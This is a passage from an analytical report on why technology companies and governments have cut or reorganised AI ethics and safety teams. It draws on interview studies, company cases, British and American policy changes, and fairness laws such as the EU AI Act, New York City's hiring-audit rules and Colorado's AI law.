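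**No veto.** Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. A fix may compete with something the product team wants, while measurement doesn't disrupt anyone's plans. One participant's team had built a fairness metric into the company's platform for A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users. Engineers could now see the metric, but getting them to act on it was harder. Participants often had little insight into what product teams finally decided, so they would have struggled to list the changes they had caused, and a manager looking for savings might conclude that there were none.

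Several participants did not want more authority and thought product managers should make the final decision, since those managers also had to consider cost and usefulness. Having a veto also does not guarantee a team's budget. Meta's launch reviewers had been able to hold features back, but the company gave product teams the final say months before it laid off many of the reviewers.

**Invisible benefits.** In the payments company, raising the threshold spared 170 honest customers from a mistaken lock and let through 80 more frauds. If new accounts behave like the old ones in the test and each fraud costs the company $500, its books will show an extra loss of $40,000. They won't show the 170 customers, because nobody records a lock that did not happen. The responsible-AI team can therefore only estimate the benefit of the change, while the fraud team can state the loss.

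An intern whom Ali and colleagues call James worked at a company that made its money from user engagement. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He saw no evidence that concrete during his time there, partly because the company's data systems were not set up to produce it.

Ahlawat and colleagues report that the difficulty of evaluating averted harms is a continuing obstacle to keeping funding, which makes this the best-supported of the five chains. This difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because companies pay for security even though the break-ins it prevents are just as invisible. They probably do so because past breaches help them estimate what the next one would cost.

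**Deadlines.** Product teams usually plan in periods of two weeks to three months, according to Ahlawat and colleagues, but collecting better data or preparing for a new kind of harm takes longer. Because the company judges product managers on launches, a manager who accepts a delay is personally worse off and gets little credit for a harm that never occurs. One participant whose team tried to track launch schedules said product teams sometimes kept release dates secret. Another thought product teams would choose a superficial fix "9 times out of 10" if responsible-AI staff were not involved. One company hurriedly added a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems.

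Economic pressure weakens these teams further. Product teams that had been willing to cooperate sometimes stopped when executives wanted products out faster. Microsoft's reorganisation in October 2022 closely fits this pattern, since the executive who announced it cited pressure for speed.

Legal exposure could plausibly weaken these teams, but this explanation has the least support. If the payments company's team writes down the gap it found between the two groups, a customer who sues could use the document to show that the company knew. A cautious manager might therefore prefer that nobody run the audit, and the company can easily close a team that runs no audits.

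But participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study described lawyers mainly as allies. One said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement can override any amount of disagreement from executives. Some people did decline to be interviewed by Ali and colleagues, either on advice from their company's lawyers or because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. That is evidence that companies limit what staff tell outsiders, not that they discourage staff from writing findings down internally.

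**Some teams depend on one sponsor.** Participants at several companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that particular leaders had provided the money and posts their teams needed. One said that such teams depend on the "whims of people in power" and that their work could disappear overnight. Twitter's ethics team and OpenAI's Superalignment team both lost their senior supporters before the companies disbanded them. Even if nobody leaves, a team can lose its sponsor when a reorganisation moves it under an executive who never asked for it.

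According to Ahlawat and colleagues, leaders' support matters more for new procedures, such as a mandatory review before launch, than for technical tools, which a team can often build with one willing product group. A fairness metric in the company's testing platform might therefore keep running after its sponsor and the whole team have gone, with engineers still seeing the results but nobody assigned to ask them about it.

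### What individual staff risk

When no procedure requires objections, employees have to volunteer them. One interviewee in Ali and colleagues' study, whom they call Dave, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one to notice a serious problem around launch and have to blow the whistle, and he saw no protection for whistleblowers. Another interviewee said that arguing loudly for a slower launch was risky because the process did not allow for it.

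The risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. A woman of colour told the researchers that the people most committed to the work often belonged to these groups, so they felt they had to speak up more often, and some colleagues responded with hostility. Many participants cited Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as evidence of what could happen. The Google dispute may therefore have discouraged people at other companies.

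Teams weaken even without layoffs when people who are tired or afraid leave and others avoid the field. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said that colleagues chose other projects because those had more resources. A manager who wants to save money can then leave a vacancy unfilled. One participant in Ahlawat and colleagues' study said that the company had laid off a senior full-time ethics employee and informally asked the participant to continue some of the work as a volunteer.

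### How teams get work into products anyway

Ahlawat and colleagues describe how ethics staff do change products. A team might start with a model that many products depend on, so that one fix reaches many users. Or it might pick a minor product where a fix is easy and nobody objects to an experiment. Once a metric or tool has proved useful there, the team builds it into systems that engineers across the company already use. Some launch reviews began as voluntary, with staff asking team by team for cooperation, and became compulsory once leaders supported them.

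How staff argue for their work matters as much as their tools. They present it as a legal requirement, a way to improve the product, or a response to a public-relations crisis. Companies briefly give them more control during such crises. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

These arguments work only for some harms. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product a company can release. A product manager who worked on fairness told them that if a problem carries no near-term legal risk and fixing it would seriously hurt the product, there is virtually no way to get the work done. Projects that help a small group of users are also hard to justify.

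Legal arguments are the most effective way for a team to get money and attention, but relying on them can lead the team to stop doing much of the work it was hired to do. One participant had worked on explaining AI systems to users until the team turned to compliance. The participant thought the team was now serving the company and the regulators more than the people who used the products. If this is common, it would help explain the survey results, in which compliance grew while the share of organisations working on fairness fell.

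### What interviews cannot show

These studies include almost none of the people who decide budgets. A finance director might say that a team duplicated work done elsewhere or gave poor advice, while ethics staff have an obvious reason to blame their company's priorities. The staff may well be right, but interviews with them cannot establish that the company's priorities were to blame.

Recruitment may also have biased who was interviewed. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. People bound by non-disclosure agreements may have had the most serious disputes to describe but been unable to discuss them, while people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. These biases would have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is stronger. To protect participants, Ahlawat and colleagues did not say where they worked, so readers cannot check whether the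 companies with the best procedures later cut fewer staff.

The interviews also do not show that these weaknesses are particular to responsible AI. Ahlawat and colleagues point out that privacy specialists and designers have faced similar obstacles when they tried to change how companies build products. Many research and advisory teams also lack a veto and depend on a sponsor. The five chains may apply to any central team without a product. If so, they would explain why companies cut ethics teams, but not why companies would cut them more than other teams.

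Frimpong's (2026) framework of "ethics suppression" does not settle why companies cut these teams either. It draws only on public documents, covers four companies and includes no causal test. Companies rarely publish their reasons for cutting one small team and keeping another, so public documents are weak evidence on this question.

It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to the newest AI companies. Most of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed concern systems that classify or predict, and the reviewers call for research inside laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressures may differ. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, while only three observed practitioners at work and two reported controlled experiments.

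Ahlawat and colleagues call for research on causes. Researchers could, for example, record before any cuts which teams had a veto, how many executives supported each one and how often their reviews delayed a launch. They could then check which teams still existed after the next round of layoffs.

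## Does defining safety as harm reduction make a team easier to cut?

Having no veto, no product and only one sponsor can weaken any advisory team. A more specific explanation for the cuts is that a safety team is easier to cut when its company defines safety as reducing harms to people from systems in use than when the company defines it as preventing catastrophe.

### The argument from the definition

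A biased system mostly hurts people outside the company, such as the artists in Microsoft's memo or the honest customers the payments company locks out. These people have no say over the company's budget, and a manager who ignores them may never face any consequences.

But catastrophic harms fall even more heavily on outsiders. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 risk each year of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage to society is $100 million a year. The company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most $1 million a year. A purely selfish owner would therefore have less reason to pay for preventing such an accident than for a fairness audit that keeps some customers from leaving.

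Harm-reduction teams also struggle to show what they have achieved, and this is again harder for catastrophic-risk teams. The payments company can measure the false-positive rate for group B before and after a change, but nobody can produce such a figure for a pandemic that did not happen. Catastrophic-risk teams do have one advantage, which is that their company may have written a rule that ties a test result to a release decision, while fairness staff often have no agreed threshold to cite.

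The two kinds of team differ more clearly in the job market. AI companies compete hard for people who can train and study large models, and many catastrophic-risk researchers have these skills. Philosophers and policy specialists have fewer rival offers, so a company risks less by letting them go. But companies also recruit technical staff for responsible-AI work. Of the 79 responsible-AI job postings that Rismani and Moon analysed, 42 were for technical researchers, data scientists or engineers. Scarce skills also protect individuals better than teams. Meta closed its Probability team even though all the team's researchers worked on machine learning.

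Harm-reduction work is easier to label political than catastrophic-risk work. Someone has to decide which groups to compare and how large a gap is acceptable, and people disagree about both for political reasons, whereas few voters want a chatbot to help someone make a pathogen. In a 2022 survey that Deng and colleagues describe, AI practitioners were more inclined to put fairness ahead of performance, while the general public leaned towards safety and privacy. A fairness team may therefore have less public support than its members expect. But politicians can attack catastrophic-risk work too, as the American government did in 2025.

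Some alignment research improves the product, which gives a company a selfish reason to fund it. The best-known example is OpenAI's InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The researchers trained a model on people's judgements of its answers. Evaluators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method made the model more useful and somewhat less toxic but did not significantly reduce bias on the researchers' tests.

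Work on bias can improve a product as well. Researchers at King's College London found that a model for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital patients did worse for people with short medical records, including younger patients and emergency admissions. They redesigned the model so that it stayed accurate for such patients, according to *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), a report by DSIT, the British technology department that funded the project. By contrast, a filter that stops a chatbot from discussing pathogens may irritate biologists with honest questions. Much of Superalignment's research was about systems that did not exist yet, so it could not improve the current product either. Whether safety work helps to sell a product depends more on the project than on the definition of safety behind it.

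Most of the argument therefore applies to both kinds of team. The differences are that harm-reduction teams have their work labelled political more easily and employ more people whom rival companies are not trying to hire.

### What the rival explanations predict

Two things other than the definition of safety could explain why a team is cut. One is whether the team is central and advisory or has authority over launches. The other is the company's circumstances, such as a new owner or a race to release a product.

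| | Definition | Position | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams most at risk | Harm-reduction teams | Advisory teams with no veto, whatever their subject | Any team the company can do without for now |
| When cuts come | At any time, especially when the subject is unpopular | After a team loses its authority or its sponsor | Soon after a takeover, a fall in revenue or a rival's launch |
| Evidence against | Catastrophic-risk teams close just as often | Companies cut teams that could block launches | Companies cut teams in calm, profitable years |

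These explanations can all be true at once, because how a team defines safety may affect its position in the company. Suppose there are 40 harm-reduction teams and 40 catastrophic-risk teams, and companies give power over launches to 10 of the harm-reduction teams and 20 of the catastrophic-risk teams. If companies close 10% of the teams with that power and 30% of the teams without it over five years, they will close 10 harm-reduction teams (25%) and eight catastrophic-risk teams (20%).

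Among teams with the same power, those that define safety as harm reduction would be cut no more often than the others. Harm-reduction teams would still be at greater risk overall, because companies had given fewer of them any power. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know why each team got the power it had.

### Checking the predictions against the companies

Microsoft is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because it closed its ethics and society team but kept its Office of Responsible AI during the same race to release OpenAI's models. Platformer counted three groups at Microsoft that still worked on AI risks after the closure. The two teams shared a definition of safety but differed in authority, which favours the explanation that a team's position in the company, rather than its definition of safety, makes it easier to cut.

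The comparison is imperfect because the two teams also did different work. Microsoft may have valued checking products against rules more than looking for harms that no rule covered, regardless of how much authority each team had.

Google's reviews support the same conclusion. The harm-reduction definition covers both privacy and fairness, but Google required privacy reviews and did not require most other ethics reviews. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that asked practitioners to rank the concerns within responsible AI. Privacy ranked first in all four, which Deng and colleagues connect with existing privacy law. Fairness ranked high in two and lower in the other two. "Harm reduction" is therefore too broad a category to predict which work a company will protect.

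Defining safety as preventing catastrophic risk does not guarantee a team's survival. OpenAI broke up its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, whose leaders had far more public standing than most ethics staff. Harm-reduction teams may still be easier to cut, and OpenAI provides some evidence that they are. It hired a new head of Preparedness in 2026 but reportedly did not replace its only dedicated ethicist. This evidence is weak because it concerns one vacant post and the new head of Preparedness later lost that role.

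The way people left also does little to distinguish teams that defined safety as harm reduction from teams that didn't. OpenAI mostly reassigned its safety staff, and Meta did the same with its Responsible AI team, which worked under the harm-reduction definition.

Rumman Chowdhury suspected that hostility to the subject was behind the cuts at Twitter, and Twitter is the case that best fits that explanation. Elon Musk's company laid off people who worked on AI safety as harm reduction, although he took safety seriously when it meant preventing catastrophe. He had warned about catastrophic risks from AI for years, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

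Twitter had no catastrophic-risk team to compare with its ethics team, and it largely spared trust and safety, whose work is more openly political. The ethics team had also lost its sponsors, and the new owner was short of money. All three explanations predict that an advisory team studying bias would fare badly at Twitter, so the case gives little reason to prefer one over the others.

In Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru, the content of the work clearly mattered. Harm-reduction researchers get most of their evidence from systems in use, so their findings often reflect badly on products the company already sells. A paper about the dangers of a future superintelligence would have been less awkward for Google Search. This may be the most convincing reason to think the definition matters, but it explains a conflict over publication better than it explains a layoff. The difference is also one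 of degree, because other safety researchers can have such conflicts too. Miles Brundage, for example, left OpenAI partly over limits on publication.

Meta's launch reviewers are the hardest case for the explanation from position. Meta took away their power to hold back launches before it laid off many of them, so a veto protects a team only as long as executives leave it in place. Position therefore better explains which teams are vulnerable at a given moment than why a company decides to weaken one.

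Circumstances help explain when the teams were cut. Between September 2022 and March 2023, Meta closed Responsible Innovation, Microsoft cut its ethics and society team twice, and Twitter laid off its team. This was a period of large layoffs, and Microsoft was also rushing to release new models. But Meta cut its reviewers in 2025, when it was much richer, and OpenAI broke up teams while it was growing fast. Circumstances also cannot explain why Microsoft kept one group and closed the other under the same pressure.

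The available evidence suggests that a team's position in the company best explains whether it was cut, though circumstances explain much of the timing. Defining safety as harm reduction probably contributes indirectly, by making executives less willing to give fairness staff authority. This judgement is based on about ten teams in five companies, and one or two well-documented cases could change it.

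### Britain's change from safety to security

Companies seldom write down what they mean by safety, so a change in the definition is hard to date. Governments do write it down, as Britain did when it announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023. The UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, gave the institute the task of exploring "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

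On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. The institute would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. It would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which his department was addressing in other ways.

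Kyle (2025) presented this as continuity in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the day of the letter, saying that the new name better reflected the priorities that staff had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, likewise said that its focus "from the start has been on security", according to Fortune (2025). The 2023 announcement contradicts them on the remit, and LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* noted that until the name change the remit had also covered AI's wider effects on society. They may still be right about the work, because the institute could have promised to explore bias and then put most of its effort into weapons and cyber-attacks. In that case, Kyle changed the institute's stated remit more than its actual work.

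The new remit covers some present harms as well as potentially catastrophic ones. Kyle kept fraud and child sexual abuse, which already harm individual people, and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. He also kept the possibility that models themselves could become dangerous without human direction. He excluded harm that an ordinary organisation causes by using a faulty system lawfully or carelessly, with no criminal or hostile state involved. The payments company's fraud classifier would therefore fall outside the remit, even though fraud is covered.

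Technology experts told The Independent that the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'" (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The critics included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of data and AI. The change would have been less worrying if another strong organisation had taken over the work on bias.

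Kyle's letter named two places where his Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was dealing with bias. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant scheme that gave four projects a little over £465,000 in total, according to DSIT's report. It ended in March 2025, the month after his letter. The taskforce that became the safety institute started in 2023 with £100 million, more than 200 times as much, though a grant scheme and a research institute have different costs.

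The scheme was small, but all four of its projects found some bias in the systems they examined. In one, researchers wrote nearly identical CVs under names that suggested different ethnic groups and genders, and asked language models to rank them. One model favoured women for a human resources job and men for a senior software engineering job. An employer who averaged the results over both jobs might have missed this bias.

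The other place Kyle named was the department's work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that a system is trustworthy. The central unit responsible for that work, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, had just ceased to exist. It had begun in 2018 as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), published on 22 January, announced that its staff would join three other parts of DSIT so that specialists would be "close to work to drive adoption" of AI. Google, Microsoft and Meta had given a similar reason for moving their staff closer to products.

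The government reorganised again in 2026. In May a minister said DSIT was "refocusing" its data and AI ethics guidance into the National Data Library, a project to make better use of public data, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). He said the guidance would stay online and departments would still have to publish records of the algorithms they use. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* then reported that the government had abolished DSIT and divided its responsibilities among other departments. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government.

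Britain's experience partly supports the argument about the definition. Once safety meant security, work on bias had to go elsewhere, and the places Kyle named were small or short-lived. But the government had dispersed its central ethics unit three weeks before it renamed the institute, and neither that announcement nor Kyle's letter mentioned job cuts. The way the department organised the work already showed that bias had become a lower priority, and the new name confirmed it.

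### "Woke AI" in American policy

The United States changed its definitions more sharply, and the change also affected work on catastrophic risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, ran the US AI Safety Institute and a consortium of outside organisations that supported it. In its original call for members, NIST listed responsible AI among the kinds of expertise it wanted.

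In March 2025 NIST sent members a revised research agreement. According to a Wired report cited in Smith (2025), *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science*, NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* instead describes an instruction to remove the three terms from members' objectives. In both accounts "AI safety" was removed along with "AI fairness", so a scientist could not have avoided the change by switching from bias to catastrophic risk.

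In February, the Trump administration was also targeting the institute's own staff in its mass firings of probationary employees, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Vice-President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". His remark suggests hostility to AI safety, but the administration was firing probationary staff throughout the federal government. Most people at the institute were probationary because it was new, so an equally new institute in another field might have been just as exposed.

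Trump's order on "woke AI" followed in July 2025. At the signing he said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), is narrower than his speech. It applies to large language models that federal agencies buy, and says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. Agencies may buy only models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

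The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI and defines the term very broadly. The definition includes discrimination on the basis of race or sex, but also distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how a model represents them, and using concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". An engineer who tests whether a model makes more mistakes about Black applicants is therefore looking for discrimination, which the order condemns. If she then attributes the gap to systemic racism, she is using a concept the order treats as ideology. The order does not forbid fairness audits, but a cautious company might stop them anyway to avoid an argument about whether they detect discrimination or promote ideology.

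One of the order's examples is a fair criticism. It describes a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings when users asked for pictures, which matches what Google's Gemini did in February 2024. Google had adjusted the model to show a range of people but made no exception for requests where this was plainly wrong, so an attempt to reduce one harm made the product less accurate. A careful test before launch could have caught the mistake, which makes the episode a better argument for doing responsible-AI work well than for not doing it.

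The instructions for carrying out the order were even milder. In a December 2025 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to write the principles into new contracts for language models. The Washington Examiner, in *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*, described this as an instruction to vendors to measure and disclose political bias.

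According to Lawfare's summary of the White House guidance, agencies must ask every vendor for basic documents, such as a model or system card, and for a way to report biased output. They may ask for bias evaluations only for certain uses. The guidance does not ban any particular model, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memo expires after two years. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) instructed its contracting officers that May.

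An order against "woke AI" thus increased demand for model cards, a standard tool of responsible AI. Companies also kept working on bias, but used the word to mean political bias. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading language models had "historically" leaned left and that it was correcting this, according to Slashdot's *Meta Says Llama 4 Targets Left-Leaning Bias*. In November Anthropic published an automated way to measure "political even-handedness" and results that compared its model favourably with competitors, Fortune (2025) reported.

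Measuring political bias takes much the same skills as measuring racial bias, and Twitter's ethics team had done both by the end of 2021. A fairness researcher could therefore keep her job by auditing for political bias instead of racial bias, but the people her earlier audits protected would lose that protection.

NIST's later decisions were also mixed. In March, the slides in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) still listed removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main guide to AI risk as one of the agency's tasks. Two months later, the agency renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium, which FedScoop saw as part of a continuing move away from safety. But ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium* (2026) lists six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security and one on "bias effects". According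 to NIST's announcement, the bias group deals with language models for intelligence analysis, so it may do little for people unfairly rejected by hiring systems.

These American policies came too late to explain the best-known corporate cuts, which happened between 2020 and 2023, but they could affect later ones. A company that sells to the government now has a financial reason to avoid the words "fairness" and "responsible AI", and a team that cannot use those words to describe its work will find it harder to defend its budget.

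### Did catastrophic risk displace ethics?

Some ethics scholars blame their losses on talk of extinction, which they argue has drawn attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming. Gebru, Mitchell, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major made this argument in March 2023, in a joint statement on the open letter that Musk had signed. They wrote that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted regulators to hold those companies responsible for what they were building now.

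The timing suggests that displacement doesn't explain most of the cuts. Meta, Twitter and Microsoft had all closed teams before that letter appeared, and there is no report that any of them gave the money to a catastrophic-risk team. OpenAI fits the critics' account better, because in 2023 it divided its trust and safety division's work among three teams, two of which focused on catastrophic risk. Britain's institute also partly fits, because it kept dangerous capabilities in its remit and left bias to others.

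Public concern about catastrophic AI risks does not seem to displace concern about immediate harms either. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. People who read headlines about catastrophic risks became more worried about them but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. However, the experiments tested only what people think after reading a few headlines. An executive with a budget for five new posts has to choose which risks those posts will cover, so displacement could still happen inside a company.

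Some catastrophic-risk researchers make the opposite complaint, that defining safety broadly dilutes it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, has used the half-joking term "AI notkilleveryoneism" because so many people now use "AI safety" for other things. A company with 100 "safety" employees, 95 of whom work on content filters, can advertise a large safety department while almost nobody there studies loss of control. Fairness researchers could make the same complaint if those 95 people worked on pathogen risks instead.

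A related worry is that some research counted as safety work makes models better at everything. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety tests with their general ability and found that many of the safety scores rose as models became more capable. A company could then present ordinary progress as progress on safety. The paper proposes keeping the term "safety" for goals that can be separated from general ability. That would make safety claims more honest, but it would also remove one argument that persuades companies to pay for the work, which is that it makes their models more capable.

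### How far the two communities work together

Other researchers want to join the two fields. In *AI safety for everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that treating safety as mainly about existential risk may put off people who approach it in other ways. They reviewed published safety research and found a great deal of practical work on current systems. Deng and colleagues also use a joint definition in their review, whose search terms include "safety" and "red teaming" as well as "fairness" and "harm".

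In practice, AI safety and AI ethics research are still largely separate. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from 12 major machine learning and language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations were between people in the same field. About 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between safety and ethics, so much of the contact could disappear if a few people changed jobs.

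The 80% figure is hard to interpret without the size of each field. If both fields were equally large and researchers chose partners at random, half of all collaborations would stay within one field. If one field had 80% of the researchers, the share with random choice would be 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). The concentration of links in so few papers is stronger evidence of a divide. Neither figure measures cooperation inside companies, where much of the work never becomes a conference paper.

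A joint team might be harder to cut because more people inside and outside the company would object, and no single label would fit all of its work. But a single decision could then harm both kinds of work. The responsibility unit that Google planned to move out of DeepMind in 2026 covered both definitions of safety, and staff doing either kind of work faced the same loss of contact with the people who build the models.

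## What has protected this work, inside companies and outside

Ethics staff get furthest with product teams when they can cite a legal duty. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed some practitioners whose companies had created whole teams to document models or make the delivery of adverts fairer because of current or expected laws.

### What the law requires

A legal duty can outlast a team, as happened with Meta's housing adverts. In June 2022 Meta settled a case in which the US Justice Department accused it of discriminating in who it showed these adverts to. It agreed to build a system that compares the people who see an advert with everyone eligible to see it, and to narrow the difference. By the end of 2023 the difference had to be at most 10% for sex on 91.7% of the adverts covered, and for estimated race or ethnicity on 81%. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team about six weeks before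 this deadline but still had to meet it. The settlement also gave engineers the kind of numerical target they often ask fairness staff for. But it covered only one product at one company, and the court's supervision was due to end in June 2026.

The European Union's AI Act covers far more companies. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. *Article 10*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also sufficiently represent the people on whom the company intends to use the system.

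Some organisations have a separate duty to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists these organisations as public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain others such as banks and insurers.

A company that sells a hiring system in Europe will therefore need someone to do work that responsible-AI teams have often done voluntarily. But the Act does not require a responsible-AI team, so the company could assign the work to its compliance department or a consultant. Article 10 also sets no maximum gap between groups, so people inside the company will still argue about how much bias is too much.

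These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to difficulties with the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance.

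Systems on the market before the December 2027 date will face the duties only if their developers substantially modify them afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A developer could sell a hiring tool to private customers in November 2027, leave it largely unchanged and avoid the bias examination. The delay may also affect hiring immediately, because Deng and colleagues found that companies often create responsible-AI posts when they expect regulation. A manager who planned to hire for August 2026 now has 16 more months before the law requires the work.

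The Omnibus also made fairness audits easier for companies that lack data on ethnicity or other sensitive characteristics. The original Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to process such data to find and correct bias, and the Omnibus extends this permission to other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary, and companies must first consider synthetic or less sensitive data. Orrick notes that the change does not require anyone to look for bias.

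The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 10 would not require the invented payments company to find out why its classifier locks out 6% of honest customers in group B. The company would still be allowed to use sensitive data to investigate, if it met the conditions.

### New York City's audits and Colorado's retreat

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it every year and must publish a summary that includes each group's impact ratio. This ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio that the software must meet.

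Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to applicants. In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, or about 5%, and the required notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to software that largely replaces or substantially assists a human decision. Each employer judges for itself whether its software does so, and one that finds a poor ratio can decide that the law does not apply and publish nothing.

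The city's enforcement has been weak too. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the department that enforces the law had received two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one that appeared to be breaking the law. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

Colorado's broader 2024 AI Act would have imposed a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination on both developers and the companies that used their systems, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). It would also have required impact assessments and risk-management programmes, creating regular work for responsible-AI staff. On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the Act was to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a law that repealed and replaced it.

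Colorado's new AI law imposes no governance duties, according to the comparison in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Companies must instead keep records, tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them, and respect certain consumer rights. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the new rules to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and predicts that companies will keep using governance frameworks to show that they took reasonable care.

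Explanations to individuals are useful, but they do not replace a fairness audit. If the payments company locks a customer's account, it might tell her that an unusual transfer raised her fraud score. She could dispute the decision, but she could not learn from that explanation that customers in her group are three times as likely to be locked out by mistake.

The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay it. In June 2026 LawFuel reported that a court had suspended enforcement until 14 days after the court decides xAI's request for an injunction. xAI will make that request only after the state finishes writing detailed rules.

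Work on catastrophic risk has also gained legal support. Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act mainly address severe risks from the most capable AI models. Under the RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A developer that stopped testing for dangerous capabilities would have to explain the change or risk breaking the law.

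Fairness staff can still cite ordinary discrimination law, but it mostly punishes unfair treatment after it happens and rarely requires companies to look for it. The frontier laws do not guarantee anyone's job either, because a company can follow a published framework with specialists spread across several departments, as OpenAI says it does for preparedness.

A legal duty can also produce paperwork instead of changes. Deng et al. and Ahlawat et al. both cite the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. The laws were vague, so companies decided what compliance meant and set up policies and procedures. Courts then began to treat those procedures as evidence of compliance, even where companies had not changed how they treated employees. A court that accepts a bias report as evidence of compliance without asking what the company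 did about it would protect the person who writes the report but do little for the people the system harms.

### Embedded staff or a central office

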